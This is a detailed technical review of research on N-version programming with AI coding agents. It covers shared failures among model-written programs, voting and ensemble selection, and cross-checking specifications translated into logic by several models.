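On these figures, the agents were individually better than the students and more similar to one another. Both comparisons need checking, because the experiments were forty years apart and differed in more than who wrote the programs.

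### Different inputs and inexperienced students

The first half is weaker because the two experiments used different test inputs. According to Knight, the students' versions ran on unevenly distributed points with coordinates between −40 and 40. The agents' versions ran on points spread evenly between −100 and 100. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), a post on the software researcher Derek Jones's blog Shape of Code, tests how much such a difference matters.

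Jones changed the test generator so that the points clustered, then reran four of the agents' programs. As the average distance between two points fell from 104 to 73, the failure rate of three programs rose by as much as 3.9 times. The fourth, in Python, failed less often. A fresh set of evenly spread inputs changed the number of failures by no more than 10% to 20%.

If clustering had the same effect on the circle fault in all 18 versions, and the other failures stayed the same, the average agent version would fail about 840 times per million, more than the students' 702. The agents' advantage could therefore disappear on the inputs given to the students' programs. The greater overlap would remain, because more failures from the circle fault would add to it.

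In *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code), Jones had already questioned whether the students were a good standard of comparison. Later experiments with human programmers found much lower error rates, and Jones took this as a sign that the students made more errors because they were inexperienced. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because they could not correct a program that failed the acceptance test.

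### Two ways to measure an angle

A new oracle could also have created some of the agents' failures. Conditions 3 and 10 hold if the angle at the middle of three points differs from a straight line by more than a limit *ε*, meaning that it is less than π − *ε* or greater than π + *ε*. Every angle has two measures, one on each side, which add up to 2π. The specification's glossary lets programmers use either one.

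In exact arithmetic, the two ways of measuring the angle always give the same result, but the program has to compare numbers to six significant digits. Suppose *ε* is 2.5 and the smaller angle is 0.641591. The lower limit, π − *ε*, is 0.641593 to six digits, so the angle is below it and the condition holds. Measured the other way, the same angle is 5.641594 and the upper limit is 5.641593. Both are 5.64159 to six digits, so they count as equal and the condition does not hold.

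The oracle used the smaller angle, while programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the larger one. Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures. These programs were probably the two versions that failed together on 10 inputs. Both versions followed the specification, so the oracle should have accepted either answer.

Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults in their experiment came from an ambiguity in the specification. They may have been right about the faults they examined, but the specification did contain an ambiguity that could make two correct programs disagree. This ambiguity supports Hoover and McCullough's complaint that the original oracle might have counted rounding differences as failures.

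The effect on the 2026 results is small. If those two versions are the ones affected, accepting both measures would raise the number of versions without failures from 27 to 29 and lower the number of coincident failures from 429 to 419. The oracle is unlikely to be wrong about the circles, because geometry determines the answer there. Its output also matched that of 27 separately generated programs on all one million inputs.

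### A specification public since 1986

The task was new to the students, but the models may have seen it in training. Lecturers use it for teaching, including at KTH, where two of the three researchers work. KTH's *Assignment #1* (2022) required groups of students to write the same program, test every condition and put their work on GitHub or a similar platform. A student with the username daDevBoat has published one group's solution as *Decide*. It follows a version of the specification that Monperrus helped to adapt in 2016.

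Correct public solutions could have made the agents look better at programming than they are, because a model might partly remember an answer instead of working it out. If several public solutions used the wrong circle, models from different companies could have learned the mistake from them. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the possible influences on their results but did not measure it, so the experiment cannot distinguish mistakes learned from public solutions from mistakes that the geometry makes likely.

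A new specification would avoid the problem, and a single experiment on one task needs repeating anyway. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a general method for testing whether programs written by language models fail independently.

### One fault behind the result

Almost all of the agents' apparent similarity comes from the circle fault. If all 18 programs had used the right circle and nothing else had changed, the average single version would still have failed about 230 times per million. The average triple would have failed about 0.03 times per million, and only on the 10 inputs that probably come from the ambiguous angle. Voting would have reduced failures more than 8,000-fold instead of threefold.

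That calculation favors the agents too much, because correcting one fault can expose others that it had hidden, and the students' results would also look better without their most damaging common mistakes. In Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026), Jones wrote that Nagel and Skrivan's earlier study of this task traced about 80% of wrong outputs to a single mistake and 16% to a second. Once those were corrected, further mistakes appeared. Jones left open whether the agents' programs would still fail together after a similar round of corrections.

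The 18 programs are also not independent evidence, because the same model wrote up to three of the 48 versions, one in each language, and a model that confuses the two circles in Rust may well do so in Pascal. Each combination of agent, model and language wrote only one program, and Ron and colleagues expected a second attempt to change the exact failure counts. Without repeated attempts, it is impossible to tell whether a model always makes the mistake or makes it about a third of the time, which matters to a project that can ask for as many versions as it likes.

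A different set of models could therefore have produced a much larger gain from voting, or none. The 2026 figures are good evidence that agents from competing companies can share a serious fault so widely that voting fails to correct it, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

### Jones's counts and the Codex programs

Jones's copy of the data, which Ron supplied, differs slightly from the published results. Shape of Code gives 426 coincident failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs, while the paper reports 419 for each language. In the later post, 14 of 59 programs each fail on 421 inputs. Jones tested two of these on five more sets of a million inputs, and their failure counts differed by up to two. The programs may therefore contain slightly different forms of the mistake, even though they failed equally often in the original run.

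The disagreement about Codex matters more. According to Ron and colleagues, none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed afterwards. If so, a project could have done better by choosing one Codex program than by voting among three programs from different suppliers. But the data in Shape of Code include two failing programs labelled Codex, one by GPT-5.1-Codex with 421 failures and one by GPT-5.4 mini with 10,052.

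The paper does not list GPT-5.1-Codex among its models, so Jones probably had results from a somewhat different set of programs. Both data sets still show the main pattern, a large group of programs with nearly the same failures. But because the sources conflict, Codex's perfect record is not a safe reason to prefer a single supplier.

Companies have since released stronger models than any in the experiment. These may make the circle mistake less often, which would reduce failures of both single versions and triples. Jones's reruns do not test this because they used the existing programs, not new ones written by newer models.

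### Useful, but for what?

Ron and colleagues call their results "the strongest evidence to date" that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice. Their data do support a benefit, since voting cut the mean failure rate by two-thirds and raised the share of systems with no observed failures from 56% to 68%. Voting gave even greater protection against picking a bad version. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while no triple failed more than 419 times. A project can also get several versions from agents at little cost, whereas each student in the original experiment spent about 48 hours on a program.

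But a threefold gain is a low standard. By Hatton's reasoning, a single program is the better choice if the same money can make it more than three times as reliable as the average version. More than half of the agents' programs were already that reliable, but the 200 acceptance tests could not identify them. Several thousand more tests would have exposed most programs with the circle fault, if the testers had a trustworthy oracle.

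Without an oracle, the same three programs would have been more useful for finding the fault than for outvoting it. A vote goes wrong if at least two of the three share the fault, which happens in 31% of triples. Testers who ran enough inputs to expose the fault and investigated every disagreement would miss it only if all three programs shared it, which happens in 5%. They would have to work out which program was right without relying on the majority, because in more than a quarter of the triples two programs have the fault and one does not.

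## Which kinds of variety reduce shared failures in AI-written code

The agents that rewrote the launch interceptor program used different models and languages, but a single geometrical mistake determined the result, so the experiment could not show which differences matter. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira, Pattabiraman, Vieira and Campos, compares the effects of model, language and prompt across 224 problems. Using different models helped most, but voting still achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

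### Twelve models and 224 problems

Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The prompts had three styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The models wrote five programs for every combination, about 200,000 in total.

Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 programming contest tasks and discarded 824 that models found too hard, 342 that they found too easy, 255 with short solutions and 6 with more than one correct output. Problems of medium difficulty produce the most informative failures, but the results may not carry over to a normal mix of work. The twelve models also didn't include the largest ones of the time, and stronger ones have appeared since.

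Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The correct outputs came from human solutions. As in the Knight–Leveson experiment, each program first had to pass a screening. This one consisted of three basic tests, and 41% of the programs failed it.

### Shared failures compared with chance

Suppose that one version fails *F*i of *T* tests and another fails *F*j. If the failures are independent and all tests are equally hard, the expected number of tests that both fail is

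*F*i*F*j / *T*.

With ten tests, a version that fails three and a version that fails five should both fail 1.5 tests on average. If the second version in fact fails all three of the tests that the first fails, they share twice as many failures as expected. Nogueira and colleagues divide the excess by its standard deviation, which is the square root of *F*i*F*j(*T* − *F*i)(*T* − *F*j) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)). In the example this is 0.76, so the score is

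*Z* = (3 − 1.5) / 0.76 = 1.96.

A score of 0 is what we would expect if the versions failed independently, and a negative score means they tend to fail different tests. On the ordinary tests, the average pair scored 2.04, about the same as the pair in the example. In the average problem, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected.

This baseline treats all tests as equally hard, but they are not, so the average score does not separate shared habits from the effect of uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Comparing pairs from one model with pairs from different models is more informative, because both kinds of pair are run on the same tests.

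On the edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of significantly dependent pairs rose to 72%. Part of the rise in the score comes from the larger number of tests. Two versions that fail exactly the same tests get the maximum score of √(*T* − 1) for *T* tests, which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the 21 edge cases. The average was 68% of the maximum on the ordinary tests and about 77% on the edge cases. If the three screening tests were among the ten ordinary ones, even this increase could disappear.

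### Model, language and prompt

To measure what voting gains, Nogueira and colleagues count a version as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. They then calculate redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible gain that the vote achieves:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of one version) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one version).

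If single versions solve 80 problems in 100, and voting raises that to 86 but would raise it to 95 if the versions were independent, the effectiveness is 6/15, or 0.4. The table compares sets whose versions all have the same model, language or prompt style with sets in which at least two versions differ in that respect.

| What the versions have in common or not | Triple, same | Triple, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
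|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Most triples drawn at random are mixed in all three respects, which is why the mixed figures are identical. The "same" columns are more useful because they show how much is lost when one kind of variety is removed and the others are left to chance. Using only one model does the most harm, while using only one prompt style makes almost no difference. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models' programs than with more of their own.

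Differences in code text exaggerate the benefit of mixing models. On a 0-to-1 measure of similarity in wording and structure, pairs of C++ programs averaged 0.76 when they came from the same model and 0.55 when they came from different models. The failure score fell proportionally less, by 0.36 from an average of about 2. Changing the prompt style lowered the failure score by only 0.03.

The choice of models matters more than simply using different ones. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with a score of 0.80. Voting among versions from these two models achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. With Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a vote among five versions was less reliable than the average single version.

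### The best single model against a vote

Across all models, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The share of unsolved problems fell by about a quarter, from 12% to 9%. Ron and colleagues measured a threefold reduction in failures on the launch interceptor task, but they counted each input separately, whereas here a single wrong output fails the whole problem.

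The absolute pass rates are hard to reconcile with the other published figures. Of all the programs, 40% passed every test. Among those that survived the screening, the rate was 68%, still well below the published 88%. Nogueira and colleagues do not explain the difference, so their comparisons between groups are safer to use than the absolute rates.

No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS 120B alone reached 0.98, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Shared failures are only part of the reason. Suppose the best version fails on 2% of problems, two average versions each fail on 12%, and all three fail independently. The two average versions outvote the best one on 1.4% of problems, and the best version fails together with exactly one of them on another 0.4%. The triple then fails on about 1.9% of problems, barely less than the best version's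 2%.

By Hatton's argument, GPT-OSS alone is the better choice here, because it left a sixth as many problems unsolved as the average version, while voting left three-quarters as many. An engineer can also identify a good model more easily than Knight and Leveson could have identified a good programmer, because each of their students wrote one program, while a model can write hundreds for earlier tasks with known answers. But a good record does not show whether the model will make a particular mistake on the next task.

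### Different failures with the same cause

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems by hand. In one problem, programs had to determine whether values on a grid were connected. Thirty-four programs passed the screening but failed later tests, in 16 patterns. Most of them shared the weakness of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values lay. Half of the 34 came from two small models.

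In another problem, many programs repeated a step a given number of times instead of calculating the result directly, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault. The strongest models never made this simple mistake, which reduced the overlap in failures on this problem.

A vote among programs with the same weakness can still correct errors if the programs fail on different inputs. But such programs are a poor safeguard, because an untested input may expose the weakness in all of them. The grid example is weaker evidence of a common fault than the wrong circle in the agents' programs, because two programs that both ignore the layout may contain quite different mistakes.

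The problems had been public since at least 2021, so the models may have learned from published solutions. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the shared failures. They argue that memorized correct solutions do not add failures, and that the strongest models had the least similar failures, whereas memorization should have made theirs the most similar. This is a reasonable argument against memorization as the main cause, but models can also learn the same wrong solution.

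### Human and AI programs in pairs

A second study of failures, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to programming language and also includes human programs. It used three number problems from the contest website that van der Meulen had studied. Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs for each problem, in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The researchers paired these programs with one another and with human programs written before language models were common. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, and divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs.

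Like van der Meulen, Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs step by step to imitate better development. The largest resulting gains mainly reflect the number of perfect programs. On a problem about factorials, the reported gain reached 1,206-fold for AI programs and 2,093-fold for human ones. The models had written 1,205 perfect programs for it. If one faulty program remains among 1,206, and a random draw can pick the same program twice, the pair fails only when both draws pick the faulty program, which happens 1,206 times less often than picking it in a single draw. The human programs included 2,091 perfect ones, so their higher figure does not show that people made more varied mistakes. Almeida and colleagues advise caution with ratios this extreme.

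The same issue affects their results on language. On the 3n+1 problem, pairing AI-written C++ programs with AI-written Java programs reduced failures 44,000-fold, compared with 4,800-fold for pairs drawn from all languages together, partly because a pair in two languages can never contain the same program twice. On another problem, Factovisors, pairing the same two languages reduced failures 349-fold for AI programs and 817-fold for human programs. Language may therefore matter more for some tasks than it did on average in the 224 problems, but these ratios are a poor guide to how much.

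There is better evidence that people and models can make different mistakes. At an average failure rate of one in 100,000 on Factovisors, pairs of one human and one AI program failed 407 times less often than single programs. The factor was 212 for two human programs and 119 for two AI programs.

In the 3n+1 problem, the program receives two whole numbers and examines every number between them. The tests covered all 5,000 combinations of a first number up to 100 and a second up to 50. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of these tests, which is exactly the number of combinations where the first number is larger than the second. The usual mistake was therefore probably to count upwards from the first number without checking the order. The commercial models' programs failed those 3,725 tests only about 2.5% of the time, while smaller open models did about as badly as people. The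 commercial models may have learned about this mistake from discussions of such contest problems, which have long been online.

Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. On Factovisors, raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the number of usable programs from 3,723 to 1,964, but the gain from pairing two AI programs was largest at the highest setting, at 4.7-fold. On the factorial problem, the gain stayed at about 1.15-fold at every temperature because nearly all the imperfect AI programs failed the same tests.

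### Asking for a different program

Running a model several times leaves variety to chance. Galápagos, an early attempt to produce variety deliberately, is a tool that uses GPT-4o to rewrite an existing function in different ways. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) tested it on 30 short functions from widely used C projects. The model wrote 600 variants in C and Go, and a checking program proved 170 of them equivalent to the originals. The tool then combined the variants of a function and stopped the program if their outputs differed.

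This protects against mistakes in the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions. Galápagos was tested on three known compiler bugs, and each time the combined function stopped instead of returning a wrong value. The bugs affected only the original function, so compiler failures became less alike. The variants still shared any mistakes in the original's logic, because each had to reproduce the original's behaviour exactly to be accepted.

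In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) counted the different algorithms in correct programs, using a language model to judge whether two programs worked in the same way. Among 25 correct solutions to an easy contest problem, people used about three algorithms on average and models about two. Merging the solutions of three models added little variety on easy problems from one contest site and somewhat more on those from another.

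*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared solutions to 1,000 problems from 24 models with human solutions. Its score estimates how many effectively different solutions a collection contains. The most varied model scored 4.84 when given the same plain request 50 times, and all 24 models together scored 6.69. A single model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 8.83 when repeatedly asked for a solution unlike its earlier ones. Three models prompted this way together scored only 9.53. With equal numbers of solutions, Gemma reached about 70% of the human score. When not asked for a different solution, the models tended to choose whichever approach was more popular among people.

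These results suggest that asking for something new produces more variety than switching to a model from another supplier. Nogueira and colleagues found that prompts hardly mattered, but the requests were different. A general request for an unconventional solution leaves a model free to make the same unusual choice every time, whereas Jangra and Muresan required their model to avoid its earlier answers. Like Lee and colleagues, they analysed only correct solutions, so neither study shows whether the failures became less alike. As with forced diversity among human teams, a new algorithm reduces shared failures only if it fails on different inputs.

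Training methods can also affect variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave models 108 tasks that described only the input and left the program's purpose open. They ran the programs and counted how many behaved differently. Models trained on human preferences produced more distinct working programs in 32 attempts than models trained only on example answers, because more of their programs ran without errors. But among the programs that ran, more were duplicates. A project that keeps three working versions from such a model may therefore get less variety than the total suggests. Since the tasks had no correct answers, the experiment could not measure shared failures.

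### When the popular program is wrong

A project can also generate many programs and keep only a few. Choosing the candidates that most resemble the others fails if models repeat the same mistakes, though it seems sensible if their mistakes differ. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, call this failure the popularity trap. Ten small and medium-sized open models each proposed ten corrections for each of 525 bugs in real Java projects. The researchers selected ten of the 100 candidates for each bug and counted the bug as fixed if any of them passed the project's tests.

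| How the ten candidates were chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the other candidates | 22–25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| All ten from the best single model | 112 |
| As different from one another as possible | 152–167 |
| Perfect choice from all 100 | 205 |

Similarity in the first row means similarity of code text. Choosing by similarity did poorly partly because it picks near copies, and ten almost identical corrections are little better than one attempt. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues did better, fixing 116 to 122 bugs, when they chose the candidates to which the models together gave the highest probability. Choosing for difference fixed the most bugs, but it gained almost nothing on a set of recent contest problems, solving at most 170, compared with 169 for one candidate from each model.

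Choosing ten candidates for their differences avoids having all ten repeat one common mistake, but it does not make the candidates' failures less alike, because the models have already written the programs. It also depends on tests that can identify a correct program among the ten, since the project must otherwise decide which one is right. This makes it closer to a search with an oracle than to a vote.

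*Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) proposes a method, EnsLLM, that makes this final choice by consensus. It compares the candidates' code and behaviour, using a tool that looks for inputs on which two programs differ, and picks the candidate most similar to the rest. Comparing behaviour improves on comparing text alone, since two programs can look alike and give different outputs. But if most of the candidates share a fault, the chosen one will probably contain it too.

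## When several models write or check the specification

If the specification is wrong, or every model misreads it in the same way, every program will contain the mistake, even if the models or algorithms differ. In the PODS reactor project, only specification faults remained at the end. A formal proof does not solve this problem, because it shows only that a program meets the requirement as written in logic.

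### Two readings of one rule

Suppose a company asks for a login system that will "lock the account after three failed attempts". Number the attempts 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule has at least two readings:

- **Consecutive failures:** the account locks at attempt *n* if attempts *n* − 2, *n* − 1 and *n* all fail.
- **Total failures:** the account locks at attempt *n* if at least three of the attempts from 1 to *n* fail.

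If a user fails twice, succeeds, and then fails again, the account stays open under the first reading and locks under the second. No shorter sequence distinguishes the two readings, because three failures in three attempts are always consecutive.

Suppose the company meant consecutive failures, but three models all count the total. Their programs may use different languages and algorithms, but all three lock the account on the fourth attempt, so the vote is unanimous. If a model also uses this reading to translate the rule into logic, a prover will confirm that every program is correct, even though a customer who mistypes a password once a year will lose access in the third year. The most obvious test, three wrong passwords in a row, passes under both readings.

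If one of the three models had produced the right reading, comparing the readings would have been more useful than voting, because the company could have settled the difference by saying whether the account should lock after two failures, a success and another failure.

### Specifications compared by machine

Researchers compared specifications before language models existed. Knight and Leveson describe how Ramamoorthy and colleagues mathematically checked two independent specifications, written in a formal language, for consistency. Developers could then correct specification faults before anyone wrote the separate programs. Bishop doubted the value of writing several specifications, but made an exception for ones that could be shown to be mathematically equivalent.

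That check now often takes little effort. Several models, or several runs of one model, translate a requirement into logic. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a set of formulas true, then searches for a case in which two translations give different results. If no such case exists, the translations are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver can return an example, such as the four login attempts, and a person can decide which translation is right.

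Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules such as refund policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model first translates the company's policy into logical rules, which staff can inspect and correct. When the chatbot gives an answer, three models separately translate it into logic, and a solver compares their translations. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three agree and the answer follows from the rules. If they disagree, it returns two of the translations and a case in which they give different results.

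An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each. This produced 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about answers the service should not have approved.

| Translations required | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three in agreement | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
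| Three of three in agreement | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |

Requiring all three to agree reduced wrong approvals by 63% but also reduced correct approvals by 47%. An approved answer was therefore only somewhat more trustworthy than before. Amazon's headline figure of more than 99% "soundness" is based on wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that approved almost nothing would also score well.

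The study did not measure how often three agreeing translations were all wrong. Some of the ten wrong approvals may have come from the policy rules, which nobody had corrected for this test, rather than from the translations. All three translations depend on those rules, so a mistake in the rules affects all three.

### How often agreeing translations are wrong

In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) had two isolated copies of Claude Sonnet translate the same requirements into logic for each of four small hardware designs. Shashank had planted contradictions and ambiguities in the designs' specifications and recorded the intended reading of each requirement. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 were equivalent to the intended reading.

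The two copies disagreed on 45 requirements, and in every case there was a real error. That is to be expected, since two different readings cannot both match the intended one. The 11 cases in which the copies agreed are more informative, because they were right in nine and wrong in two. Both errors concerned an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices goes next. The specification was meant to describe a fair rotation, but both copies took an ambiguous sentence literally and moved the priority along by one position. Eleven cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the two errors show that agreement does not prove a reading is correct.

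The comparison still helped. The study included 244 cases in which a faulty design broke a requirement. Checking the design against a single model's translation wrongly certified 56 of them. Requiring proofs against both translations, without comparing the two, reduced this to 10. The strictest practical rule also required the two translations to be equivalent given the other requirements, and those requirements to be proved too. It certified none of the 244. However, on correct designs it accepted only 31 of 104 translations without human review, compared with 92 when a single translation was enough.

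In a later experiment on program code, the same method did certify requirements that the programs violated. A request for a gift card system set a limit of $500, added a $5 bonus to loads of $100 or more, and required an error for "a load that would take it over" the limit. Shashank intended only the load to count toward the limit, so an empty card should accept $495.01. Two separate translators and three programming models all counted the bonus too, which ruled out that load. Their reading is sensible, and many shop owners might prefer it. But the method certified the requirement as met even though all three programs broke it as Shashank had intended it, and further proofs only confirmed the shared reading.

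In a task about saving files safely, both translators also took a rule about forcing data onto the disk to mean that the program did not have to empty its own buffer first. A program that skips this step can lose data. Shashank planted this fault in one program, which then passed every model's tests and met every requirement as both translators had written it.

Someone had flagged the phrase as ambiguous in all three tasks where the translators agreed on the wrong reading. Shashank therefore added another translator, instructed to choose an answer the others had not chosen. If its translation differs in a way that matters, the question goes to a person. In the account example, this would reveal the difference between consecutive and total failures even if every model had first chosen the same reading. The extra translation removed the three false certificates for the gift card system. It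 also blocked 12 of 87 correct certificates across the ten code tasks, though a later rule reduced that number to three. Shashank designed both rules after seeing the failures, so they need testing on new tasks. Neither rule helps with a phrase that nobody has flagged.

All the translators in this study were Claude models. Models from different companies may share fewer misreadings, but they do share some. In one programming problem described in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), at least *n* − 1 of *n* rectangles must have a point in common. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this condition out of their formal specifications, although they included the simpler limits on each rectangle's coordinates. This single example does not show how often models from different companies make the same omission.

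### Other ways to compare a translation

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a round trip instead of two separate translations. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repairs, the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

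A separate language model compared the original English with the reconstructed version. Across all the repair methods, it flagged a change in meaning in 16% of cases where the formulas were equivalent and 28% where they were not. The comparison model is unreliable on legal text, so these figures are not error rates. They still suggest that equivalence is evidence of a faithful translation, though far from conclusive.

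The round trip can miss mistakes because the second translator sees only the first one's interpretation. If the first formula counts total failed logins, the English version will probably read "three failures in total". The second formula will then match the first, although both are wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with omissions, since a condition that the first translation drops may never reappear. Two translators who both start from the original text are more likely to expose such mistakes.

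*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) has one model produce ten translations and uses a solver to group the equivalent ones. If most fall into one group, the method accepts that group. If the split is closer, it makes another model call to choose between the two largest groups. If the translations are widely scattered, it may discard the example. Choosing the largest group worked better than choosing a translation at random, and one of the two largest groups usually contained the correct answer. The published comparison does not show how often a nearly unanimous group was wrong.

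*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks a model's translation without using a second model. It derives the possible readings of a sentence by fixed linguistic rules and certifies the translation if it is equivalent to at least one of those readings. This removes one source of shared mistakes, but if the rules allow both readings of an ambiguous sentence, a translation with the reading the writer did not intend will still pass.

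### What disagreement proves

Disagreement gives firm information about error, whereas agreement does not. Take two programs, A and B, and a task with one correct output for each input. Let *e*A and *e*B be their error rates, and let *d* be the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. There are three ways for at least one program to be wrong:

- If only one program is wrong, the input adds one error and one disagreement.
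- If both are wrong with different outputs, it adds two errors and one disagreement.
- If both are wrong with the same output, it adds two errors and no disagreement.

Let *u* be the share of inputs in the second case and *s* the share in the third. Adding up the errors gives

*e*A + *e*B = *d* + *u* + 2*s*.

Since *u* and *s* cannot be negative, the average error rate is at least *d*/2. Two programs that disagree on 6% of inputs have an average error rate of at least 3%. If they also give the same wrong output on another 10% of inputs, the average is at least 13%, but they still disagree on only 6%.

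Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate. If both programs give the same wrong output on every input, *d* is 0 and both error rates are 100%. In the launch interceptor experiment, two AI programs with the wrong-circle fault could fail on the same inputs with the same wrong output.

The lower limit also holds only when there is a single correct output. If the specification allows two, as with the ambiguous angle in the launch interceptor task, correct programs can disagree.

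### Estimating error without an oracle

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this limit into a practical test. They drew programs repeatedly from one model, so the average error rate of two programs is that model's error rate on the task. They proved that the chance that two such programs differ on an input, which they call "incoherence", is at most twice that error rate.

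They tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. They used reference programs only to check how well the method worked. The table gives averages over all 16 models, with the lower limit calculated from the published disagreement rates.

| Measure | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
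| Actual error rate | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Disagreement between programs | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Lower limit on the error rate | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Tasks with errors on which programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error rate on tasks with no disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The lower limit was correct but captured only about a fifth of the actual error on MBPP and about a quarter on HumanEval. Disagreement worked better as a warning signal, identifying about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Ranking the models by disagreement also gave nearly the same order as ranking them against the reference programs, so disagreement can help a project choose between models when nobody has written the correct answers.

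The last row measures the errors that a check for disagreement misses. On MBPP tasks where the researchers observed no disagreement, the average error rate was still nearly 19%. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors may reflect vague task descriptions or mistakes in the reference programs. When a description is vague, however, a model is also likely to interpret it the same way every time.

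Generating more programs per task exposed more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Detection also rose when the model chose its words more randomly. Newer models solve far more of these short tasks, so their error rates should be lower, but the method has the same limits.

### Tests and code from the same model

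A test pairs an input with an expected output, so a set of tests is like a second version of the program that covers only a few inputs. If the program fails a test, either the program or the test is wrong. If it passes, the two agree, but they may still share any number of errors. A model that counts total login failures instead of consecutive ones will probably also write tests in which the account should lock after two failures, a success and another failure.

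Tests can share a program's mistakes if the model sees the code before writing them. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code tended to repeat its faults. These tests had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently. A project can reduce this effect by having the tests written before the code or by using a model that has not seen the program to write them.

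Hiding the code from the model that writes the specification does not remove a mistake that comes from misreading the task. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the solution had to select at least as many black balls as white ones. A model's program always selected equal numbers. A separately generated postcondition (a formal statement of what the output must satisfy) used the same calculation, so it accepted the wrong program.

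A model's own tests may reveal little about a faulty request. In Shashank's ten programming tasks, each request contained two rules that could not both hold, so every program had to break at least one. Three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, wrote 30 programs with between 18 and 745 tests each, and every program passed its own tests. A project that relied on those tests would have missed all 33 violations. The models usually noticed the conflict, mentioning it in 25 of their 30 summaries, but they wrote tests that matched their own solution to it.

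Exchanging tests between models helped only where the models had made different choices. In a shop checkout task, shipping became free at $50, but adding an item was never supposed to lower the total. The three models resolved this conflict in three different ways, and up to 212 of one model's 745 tests failed on another model's program. In the other nine tasks, all three models resolved the conflict in each task the same way. The models' own tests were still good at finding ordinary mistakes. In a system that limits repeated requests, they caught a planted fault that Shashank's main set of test inputs had missed.

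### Postconditions that are too weak

A model can also write a specification that is true but too weak to reject a wrong program. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a program that fills in the unknown letters of one string so that another string's letters appear in it in order. The model wrote a correct program only 7% of the time and made one particular mistake 23% of the time, so a vote among its programs would have selected the wrong one. In 73% of attempts, its postcondition did not fully check the answer "impossible", so it accepted both the correct program and the common wrong one.

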